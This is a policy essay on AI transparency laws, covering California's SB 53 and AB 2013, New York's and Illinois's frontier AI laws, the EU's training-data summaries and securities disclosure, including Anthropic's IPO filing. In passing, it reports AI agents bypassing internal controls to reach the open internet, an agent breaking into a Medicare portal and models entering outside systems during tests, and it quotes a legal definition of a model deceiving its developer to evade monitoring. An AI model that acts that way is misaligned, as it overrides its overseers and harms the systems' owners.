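Shen and colleagues identify three mistaken assumptions behind laws on AI training data and name each after the gap it leaves between a law and its purpose.

The specification gap arises when legislators ask for information that doesn't serve their purpose. AB 2013, California's law on training data, makes developers say whether their data includes personal information. But a woman can't tell from a "yes" whether a company trained on her blog. She needs what the paper calls membership access, a way to submit a document and find out whether it was in the training data. No current policy requires this. It would be difficult to provide, partly because paraphrases and translations make it unclear whether two documents count as the same.

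The enforcement gap arises when nobody checks that disclosures are accurate. The paper's example is nutrition labels, which many people treat as a model for AI. In 1994 the FDA found that 48% of the products it sampled had labels with inaccurate vitamin A and C content. Yet both federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

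Claims about training data are even harder to check. A chemist can measure the vitamins in a cereal, but outsiders who have only the finished model can't reliably work out what it was trained on. Models don't reproduce all of their training data, and they sometimes produce passages that weren't in it, so an inspector would need access to the data itself.

The impact gap arises when accurate information doesn't change behavior as legislators wanted. After US law required labels to declare sesame, a common allergen, more foods listed it and some bakers added it on purpose, which left people with the allergy fewer foods to choose from. A company is less likely to be punished for declaring sesame that isn't there than for failing to declare sesame that is. Google's statement under AB 2013 that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material is a similar precaution. It protects Google if anyone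 complains of an omission, but it doesn't help an author find out whether Google used her book.

### Following one company's summaries

The EU also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) devised 242 checks to grade these summaries. By 12 January 2026 they could find only five, none from a major developer. Enforcement began on 2 August. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, reports in *GPAI Training Transparency* that it had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by its latest count. It lists another 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one. The prospect of fines probably explains much of this growth.

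Getting companies to publish is only the first step. The table shows Anthropic's summaries for its Claude models from the point of view of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had copied Reddit users' comments to train Claude. Most of the details come from the lab's August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

| Step | What happened |
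|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a summary | Mostly: the lab has graded eight, but could find none for six earlier models |
| Affected people can find it | With difficulty: the researchers came across the page by accident |
| It contains the fact they need | No: it names no websites that Anthropic copied from |
| They act on it | Reddit had already sued without it |
| Anthropic changes how it collects data | The lab reports no such change |

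Disclosure fails at the third step. The EU's template requires developers to list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But in August the lab found that no developer had said which sites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used. The archive changes with each new collection, so a site owner can't tell which pages a developer took from it.

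Experts may succeed where Reddit's lawyers could not. The lab's grades led to press coverage, and the EU's AI Office is now investigating whether companies comply with the rule. So far the grades have hardly changed. All eight of Anthropic's summaries got a D+ for usefulness, as did all six of OpenAI's, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra. But the AI Office has been able to enforce the rule for only four months, and companies might not revise their summaries until it fines a company or threatens to.

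Developers can produce good summaries with this template. Pleias, a small French company, got an A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus got an A and an A+. Both developers train on data they have documented openly, so they have much less to fear from naming their sources.

### How AI differs from restaurants and factories

AI differs in at least five ways from the industries that already have disclosure laws. It has no agreed units of risk and no long accident record, which weakens the case for disclosure, at least as a guide for customers. The speed of change, the danger from attackers and the small number of companies mostly affect who should receive the information and in what form.

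Nobody has an agreed measure of how likely a model is to deceive its users or help someone make a weapon, whereas a restaurant inspector can count rodent droppings and measure the temperature of the food. A single safety grade for a model might work no better than the color-coded terror alerts that the US government introduced in 2002. Fung, Graham and Weil explain that most people couldn't picture the threat behind each color and that the colors gave them little idea what to do.

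This is a good argument against grades, but a weaker one against publishing detailed results. The 1934 rules on company accounts came before accountants had agreed how to measure much of what the accounts contained. The profession began to issue common standards only a few years later. Some facts about AI already have clear units, including training compute, the number of incidents and the days a company took to report each one.

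AI developers replace models so quickly that a yearly report would often describe one already replaced. Developers should instead report at each release and after any major change, and report separately on practices that outlast a single model, such as how they monitor their agents. Speed is also an advantage, because an AI developer can strengthen a safeguard within weeks. According to Fung, Graham and Weil, carmakers needed three or four years to design a new car, so they couldn't respond quickly when buyers avoided vehicles that tended to roll over.

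A precise account of how an AI safeguard fails could help someone get past it, whereas a restaurant's hygiene grade doesn't help anyone poison its customers. Chemical plants pose a similar problem, so the US government keeps their worst-case accident scenarios off the internet but lets people read them in supervised reading rooms. The danger justifies restricting who sees some details, but not hiding from the public that a serious weakness existed and how long it lasted.

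Disclosure rules are easier to enforce in AI than in food. American food regulators face hundreds of thousands of claims on labels, while a single agency could read every report from the dozen or so frontier developers. But AI customers have less power than food shoppers, because they may find no alternative if every leading developer collects data in the same way. People who never use a model can't punish its developer by switching to another one. They depend on courts, regulators and elected officials, who therefore need the information more than customers do.

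The small number of developers also makes it harder to copy aviation's system of anonymous reports. Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot because thousands of others fly similar routes. If only three companies have a model that can find flaws in widely used software, rivals will probably guess which one reported an incident involving such a model.

**The accident record.** Nutrition labels list fat and salt because decades of medical research linked them to disease. Nobody has comparable evidence about which published facts predict harm from AI, so legislators may pick the wrong ones, and companies may improve their scores without making anyone safer. This is the most serious of the five differences, but it strengthens the case for incident reports, which would help build that evidence. For now, a law should require more reporting of what went wrong and make few claims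 about which test scores mean a model is safe.

### Could a disclosure law make matters worse?

Some critics agree that the market produces too little information but expect government to do no better. One danger is capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to control them. George Stigler, the economist who doubted that American securities law had helped investors, argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation and have it designed for their own benefit.

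AB 2013 gives some support to this view. Shen and colleagues trace how it changed as companies and their lobbyists objected. The original bill required "a description" of the training data, while the final law requires "a high-level summary". Legislators also let developers give a range for the number of data points and added several exemptions. Each change had a plausible reason, such as protecting trade secrets, but together they removed most of the detail that would have made the law useful.

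Large companies can also gain from a demanding law if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The EU grades are evidence against this in at least one case, since several of the best summaries came from small developers and public projects, while the largest companies got mostly Cs and Ds. Other kinds of regulation are also open to capture. Companies would have even more reason to influence a licensing system that decided who could sell a model.

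xAI, which has sued to block AB 2013, argues that the law destroys trade secrets and that competitors would be its real beneficiaries. Competitors are expert readers, so they may learn something from a summary that means nothing to customers. But summaries as vague as those that OpenAI and Google have published under the law are unlikely to teach them much. A more demanding law would have to take xAI's objection more seriously.

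Box-ticking is a more immediate danger, and the AI Accountability Lab thinks most developers are already doing it with their EU summaries. Even if nobody reads the paperwork, officials who chase missing forms have less time to pursue worse conduct. Legislators can reduce the problem by requiring names, numbers and dates, which make it harder to respond with generalities, and by giving one agency the staff to check them. Shen and colleagues recommend that each law have a clear purpose, a standard format and penalties in proportion to the violation.

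Even dull or vague disclosures can have some effect. Fung, Graham and Weil report that when US law made chief executives sign off on their companies' toxic pollution figures, some told researchers they had to think about total pollution for the first time. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the forms AI vendors filled in for local governments, though vague, helped officials start a conversation with the vendors. Neither effect alone would justify an expensive law.

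Ben-Shahar and Schneider's most worrying charge is that disclosure drives out better regulation by letting legislators say they have dealt with a problem. California's SB 53 is a possible example because it followed a stronger bill, but the governor had already vetoed that bill, so the likely alternative was no law.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, advise policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then look for a response that would help. That is good advice, but policymakers may need compulsory reports from frontier AI developers to find out which problems those are. A legislature could set a date to review the reports and decide whether to adopt stricter rules or repeal the reporting duty, which would reduce the risk that it requires disclosure and then does nothing more.

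## Which laws already require AI developers to disclose, and what have they produced?

Three American states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose safety information. California also has a law on training data, and the European Union regulates companies that supply general-purpose AI models there. Only the Californian and European rules are fully in force so far. Because of these rules, companies have produced more documents about training data, and some of their safety promises have become legal duties. The public can't tell how many safety incidents companies have reported, because those reports are confidential.

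### Three state laws with nearly the same wording

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The three laws share their main definitions almost word for word, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as an apparently coordinated set.

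All three laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The table compares the texts of the laws, taken from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

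| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer publishes | A short report with each new frontier model: release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions | Same | Same |
| Large developers also publish | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Same | Same, plus the redacted report of a yearly independent audit |
| Large developers send the state in confidence | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use, every three months or on a schedule the developer chooses | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Same as New York |
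| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028 |
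| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The laws set deadlines and penalties that the voluntary promises companies made at Seoul lacked. A developer must publish its report before or on the day it releases a frontier model, so a model card three weeks late, like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be a violation in California if the model passed the compute threshold. A large developer that significantly changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. The state can also fine it for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about the framework.

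The laws are much less specific about what a framework must contain. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standard and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. A company that promises little can therefore comply more easily than one that promises a lot. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. That is a sensible way to manage legal risk, but readers have to check which of a company's promises the state can enforce.

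Amendments also made SB 53 milder before it passed. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal use confidential. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue, and bad publicity from a violation would probably cost it more.

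New York dropped a requirement that developers hire auditors after months of negotiation in which industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its audit requirement, but the auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law, not whether its framework is any good. New York did, however, give its new AI office an unusual power to consider further reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without another law. If the office uses this power, New York's law could become the most demanding of the three.

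### Most known incidents would not count

A 72-hour deadline sounds strict, but it applies only to a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define in the same way. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
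- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

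The Medicare breach probably doesn't meet this definition. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the public record doesn't suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI to get into the portal. So even New York's deadline probably wouldn't have shortened Australia's wait. A company also wouldn't have to report that a foreign government had stolen its best model's weights, unless the theft led to death or injury.

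The break-in at Hugging Face is a closer case. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that its agents bypassed internal controls and reached the open internet. If the agents misled OpenAI's monitors to do it, the clause on deception might apply. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue that bypassing a control isn't the same as deceiving the developer, or that the episode didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

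A reasonable argument for a narrow definition is that a small state office could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. But a narrow definition also excludes near misses, which made NASA's aviation reports useful. California lets companies report incidents that involve smaller models, but doesn't require it.

### What SB 53 has produced in its first year

The framework requirement has probably had less effect than one might infer from the number of documents, because the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The legislature acknowledged this in the law and cited the inconsistent quality of their reporting to justify it. Nobody has yet shown that the required reports contain better evidence about risk than the voluntary ones did.

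Incident reports are new, but California exempts them from its public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, combined figures each year from 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents, if any, companies have reported. Even these figures may be sparse, because the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety.

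The best-known complaint under SB 53 came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project, in February 2026. OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment for such models. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute shows that the law can let outsiders compare a release with a binding promise, but also that vague wording in a framework can protect the company that wrote it.

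*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance.

On 16 November 2026, California went to court over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. The case is too recent to show how well the state can enforce disclosure.

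In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's basic approach. They argue that governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and is meant to let officials verify it, but verification is the weak part. The report's authors want California to build up the organizations that can test and assess models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

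Some of the report's contributors have an interest in the result. One has since joined the California office that runs the reporting system, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Their criticisms of the law are still persuasive, because its text does have the gaps they describe.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors free markets, also supports compulsory transparency. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This supports the choice to require transparency, but it isn't evidence that the state laws have made anyone safer.

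### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Act requires developers to give much more information to officials than to the public.

Every developer must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. It covers the model's design and size, where the training data came from and how the developer selected it, the training compute, and the known or estimated energy use. Frontier developers refuse to publish most of these facts. Developers must also adopt a copyright policy, publish the summary of training data discussed earlier, and give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do.

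The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have. These developers must test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

Developers that follow the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice send the AI Office a framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk. The code also gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It is much stricter on stolen weights than the American laws.

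Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to withdraw it from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

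The visible result so far is more training-data summaries, many of them vague. The technical documentation may be a bigger achievement, but outsiders can't judge it because only officials are allowed to read it.

### California's law on training data

AB 2013 covers more systems than SB 53 but requires less detailed disclosure. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems available to Californians, including free ones. According to the bill summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), it covers systems released since the start of 2022, and developers must update their disclosures before releasing a substantial modification.

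The law lists 12 items for the developer's summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the period of collection, and whether the data includes copyrighted material, licensed material, personal information or AI-generated text. The answers can be very general, and the law sets no penalty of its own and doesn't assign an agency to check them. California's attorney general could presumably use the state's general law on unfair business practices, but would first have to show that a summary was too vague to count as "high-level".

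Taken together, the laws cover some subjects twice and others hardly at all.

| Information | What the public must get | What officials can get in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | General summaries (AB 2013 and the EU) | Sources and methods of selection (EU) |
| Training compute and energy | Nothing | Figures for each model (EU) |
| Risk tests | Summaries at release (state laws) | Detailed reports (the EU's code) |
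| Incidents | Combined figures (state laws) | Individual reports (state laws and the EU) |
| Internal use | The developer's general approach to its risks (state laws) | Summaries of risk assessments (state laws) |
| What customers use models for | Nothing | No regular reports |

The gaps in the middle column roughly match the subjects on which companies already disclosed least. American legislators mostly required companies to disclose what the leading ones were already willing to publish, which probably helped the bills pass. As a result, those laws do little about the information companies have the strongest competitive reason to hide.

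### What Anthropic's statement means for the 10^26 threshold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, states that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, so a law that uses this threshold to cover the most capable models may miss some of them.

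A model whose original training run falls below the threshold may still be covered, because all three laws also count any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. For example, if a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. Counting the later stages doesn't raise the figures for Claude, though. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee clarified that the company's figures already include them.

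Anthropic very likely remains covered, because training a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" leaves room for a few such models. A reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold. If so, Anthropic would still have to have a framework and protect whistleblowers.

But the duties to publish a report at release and to notify the state of incidents apply only to frontier models. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a system card for a Claude model below the threshold, however capable the model is. The law would not apply to a company that kept all its models below the threshold.

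The state laws are also unclear about models trained on other models' output. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, uses it to write training material, and then trains a smaller model on that material with 5 × 10^25. The smaller model may have much of the larger one's ability, but the state laws don't specify whether the computing power behind the training material counts. The preamble to the EU's law says that generating synthetic data does count.

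Critics had already warned that the fixed threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, could cover routine development while missing smaller models with worrying abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) argues that an overly broad definition burdens fairly harmless models.

A compute threshold still has advantages. A developer can predict before training whether it will cross the line, and nobody has to agree on how to measure danger. Judging models by capability would mean choosing tests, and a developer might then train a model to score just below the limit. A threshold based on training cost has another problem, because the cost changes with the price of computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's law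 originally also required a training cost above $100 million. At the chip speed used earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million hours on an H100. That costs $139 million at $2 an hour but $69 million at $1, so falling prices alone would have taken the same model out of the law.

The EU's law handles exceptions better because it depends much less on one number. Its threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk. These provisions give officials more discretion and companies less certainty.

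California can't change its threshold so easily, because only the legislature can change the law's definitions. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, and it has to consider whether outsiders could verify which models a definition covers. At present they can't, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish training compute. If a company releases a model without a risk report, outsiders can't tell whether the company broke the law or the model was too small to be covered.

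A modest improvement would be to require companies that already count as large developers to state whether each new model passed the threshold. Rivals would learn very little from a yes-or-no answer. A stronger improvement would be to apply the reporting duties to a large developer's most capable models regardless of training compute, so that a more efficient training method would no longer exempt those models.

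### Do the laws burden small firms?

SB 53's thresholds address most of this objection. Very few companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. Those that can but have revenue of $500 million or less only have to provide a basic report on each frontier model and notice of critical incidents. They don't need a framework, quarterly summaries or an auditor. An ordinary model card can serve as the report if it contains the required facts.

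Start-ups that build on someone else's model have even fewer disclosure obligations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. Fine-tuning a downloaded model shouldn't change that in California or New York, because their definitions depend on the computing power the company itself used. Illinois's law is less clearly worded but probably has the same effect. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

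AB 2013 is harder to defend on this point because it has no minimum for computing power or revenue. A two-person company that fine-tunes a model and offers it to the public may need to publish the same 12 items as Google. This takes little work if the company kept good records, but it may know almost nothing about how the original developer trained the model. Small companies are also the least able to pay a lawyer to work out what they should disclose.

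The revenue test creates the opposite problem, because a well-funded company can have little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a frontier model, it would not count as large. The civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. Smaller developers have to report critical incidents, but the laws set no fine for failing to do so.

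### Does compulsory disclosure violate free speech?

xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013 is the main test of this objection so far. Besides claiming that the law takes its trade secrets, the company argues that California is forcing it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. That is not a final ruling.

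American courts let governments require businesses to disclose some facts. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed a state to require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information about a service, if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Much of what AB 2013 requires seems to fit that description. Whether a dataset contains licensed material, for example, is a matter of fact, and disclosing it doesn't commit xAI to an opinion. xAI's best reply is that *Zauderer* usually applies to advertising or the terms of a sale, and that customers don't choose a chatbot based on when its developer collected data.

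Laws that require companies to report their own judgments are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X in its challenge to a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The same court found that another California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. Companies had to give those assessments only to the state, so keeping disclosures confidential doesn't necessarily avoid the First Amendment problem.

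An opponent of SB 53 could argue that requiring a framework also compels an opinion, in this case about catastrophic risk. The state's best answer is that it is regulating dangerous conduct, such as failing to secure a model that can help build weapons, and not requiring developers to give views on disputed kinds of speech. It can add that developers choose their own thresholds. I expect requirements to disclose facts such as dates, quantities and incidents to survive a challenge more easily than requirements to publish assessments of risk, and those facts are also more useful to readers.

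### Federal law and pre-emption

No federal law fills the gaps. Merken and Scarcella found no general duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior, deception or alarming new abilities that haven't yet caused concrete harm. Other rules apply only in particular circumstances. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about safety. But a developer that discovers alarming behavior in a test may not have to tell anyone if there is no breach, injured customer or effect on investors.

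Some people in Washington also want to remove the state laws. Congress can override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and AB 2013 stay in force unless a court or Congress acts. KPMG (2026) warned companies in August that the future of the state laws was unclear.

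The most concrete threat is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it, and the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* on the legal site Lawfare, expects that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the differences between states. California is considering stricter rules, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

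The three state frontier AI laws are so similar that companies' fair complaint about having to follow 50 different laws hardly applies to them yet. A developer could write one framework for all three states and report every incident by New York's deadline. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

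Each state law also lets a developer follow a designated federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits. A federal law that met these conditions would extend the duties to the whole country, but one that blocked the state laws without replacing their reporting duties would leave the United States with less information about frontier AI than it is due to receive now.

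## Could investors, customers and insurers force disclosure?

Investors, customers and insurers can demand information without a new AI law by refusing to buy a developer's shares, pay for its product or cover its risks until it answers. Investors have the strongest legal support, because American securities law requires any company that sells shares to the public to tell them what could affect their money. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, this law made it reveal a lot about its finances but much less new information about the dangers of its models.

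### What counts as material

A company listed in the United States files an annual report, the 10-K, with audited accounts and a discussion of risks. Between annual reports, it reports important events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require an 8-K, while others, including cyberattacks, require one only if they are material.

The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, companies weigh the probability against the size of the effect. Suppose a developer might lose a $5 billion lawsuit. If the company is worth $5 billion, losing would probably bankrupt it, so investors need to know. If the company is worth $1 trillion, losing would cost it 0.5% of its value, so it might not disclose the lawsuit, even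 though the victims' losses are the same.

Companies don't have to publish every material fact. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that silence alone doesn't break the main rule against securities fraud, so investors who sue under it must show that the omission made something else the company said misleading. A specific list of required facts is therefore more useful than a general duty to be honest.

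Being publicly traded doesn't seem to make a company open about its models. Amazon, Google and Meta were all publicly traded when the Stanford-led team scored them for transparency in 2025, and as a group they did no better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then private.

### How large companies stayed private

Even an unlisted company may have to report publicly once it is large enough. Moini explains in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that the Securities Exchange Act, as amended in 1964, required a company to file public reports once it had 500 shareholders and more than $1 million in assets. Google and Facebook both grew towards the shareholder limit, and since they would have to publish their accounts anyway, they had less reason to stay private.

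The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not "accredited" (wealthy or high-earning). Employees paid in shares no longer count. Investors who pool their money in a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold the shares, count as one shareholder. A developer with 40 such vehicles of 100 investors each, and 5,000 employees paid in shares, could therefore have only 40 shareholders for this purpose.

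Congress wanted to spare growing companies the cost of reporting, and Moini accepts that the law achieved this. But nobody in 2012 was planning for private companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the public learned about OpenAI's 2025 accounts from press reports of $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs.

Strauss and colleagues propose counting the investors behind each special purpose vehicle, narrowing the exemption for employees, and capping private fundraising, for example at $1 billion over a company's lifetime. Moini proposes requiring frontier developers to report once they reach a certain size, measured for instance by valuation or revenue, without requiring them to list their shares.

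A revenue test would probably need an act of Congress, although Moini thinks it would not. The SEC can change how companies count shareholders, but the Securities Exchange Act sets the limits. A revenue test would also miss a well-funded company with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, but a cap on fundraising would catch it.

Some developers have since entered the system anyway because they needed capital. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, listed in June 2026, and OpenAI is expected to follow in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

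### A place for AI in company reports

Once a developer is listed, the rules still don't mention AI specifically. In October 2025 Strauss and colleagues proposed copying the SEC's approach to cybersecurity, which began with guidance in 2011 and became a binding rule in 2023. Their plan has four parts:

- guidance on which AI events are material, with examples such as major outages, widespread model failures and significant changes to safeguards;
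- a new 8-K item for AI incidents;
- a standing section of the 10-K on who oversees AI, how the company tests and monitors it, and which suppliers it depends on;
- enforcement against "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about a company's AI.

A company would have to file when an AI incident affected its business, for example when a model mispriced loans. This avoids arguments about which models are dangerous, but it also limits what companies would report. If OpenAI had been a listed company when its agent broke into the Medicare portal, it could have argued that the breach was too small to matter to investors, and the Australian government might have learned nothing from an 8-K filing.

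Strauss and colleagues sorted AI-related 8-Ks by type as well as tone. Companies filed most of them under a voluntary catch-all heading, which suggests they don't know where AI news belongs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia each filed only nine to 14 in almost three years. These low counts support the case for a standing annual section, because a very large company seldom has an AI event big enough to need its own report.

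Their finding that two-thirds of the filings were positive is weaker evidence of concealment. They used a small language model to judge the tone and did not compare the results with those for filings on other subjects, which may be just as positive.

Enforcement can stop some false claims. In March 2024 two investment advisers agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000 for saying they used AI in ways they did not. But a company can also avoid this kind of penalty by saying less.

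### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic (2026) gave the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026 and published the document on 26 October, less than a month before its shares began trading. Some of the contents had leaked by then, and Almazora (2026) reported figures from it in September in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Augment, which has a stake in Anthropic, notes in *Anthropic's S-1* that a competitor's filing, evidently SpaceX's, had disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract.

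| Subject | What Anthropic reported in October | What was already public |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs | $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development | How Anthropic divides its computing power, from its September report |
| Profit | Its first operating profit, in the second quarter | An operating loss of over $8 billion for 2025, from the leak |
| Future contracts | Hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power | A total of $518 billion, from the leak |
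| Incidents | Four models got into outside systems during security tests | All four incidents, from July and September |
| Oversight | A warning that Claude does more and more of the company's safety research | Figures on how much of its AI research AI does, from the September report |

The financial details are the most useful part of Anthropic's IPO filing, and they help show how hard it would be for the company to slow down. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the computing bill went on serving customers. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of contracts and calculates that Anthropic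 can't cancel 70% of them.

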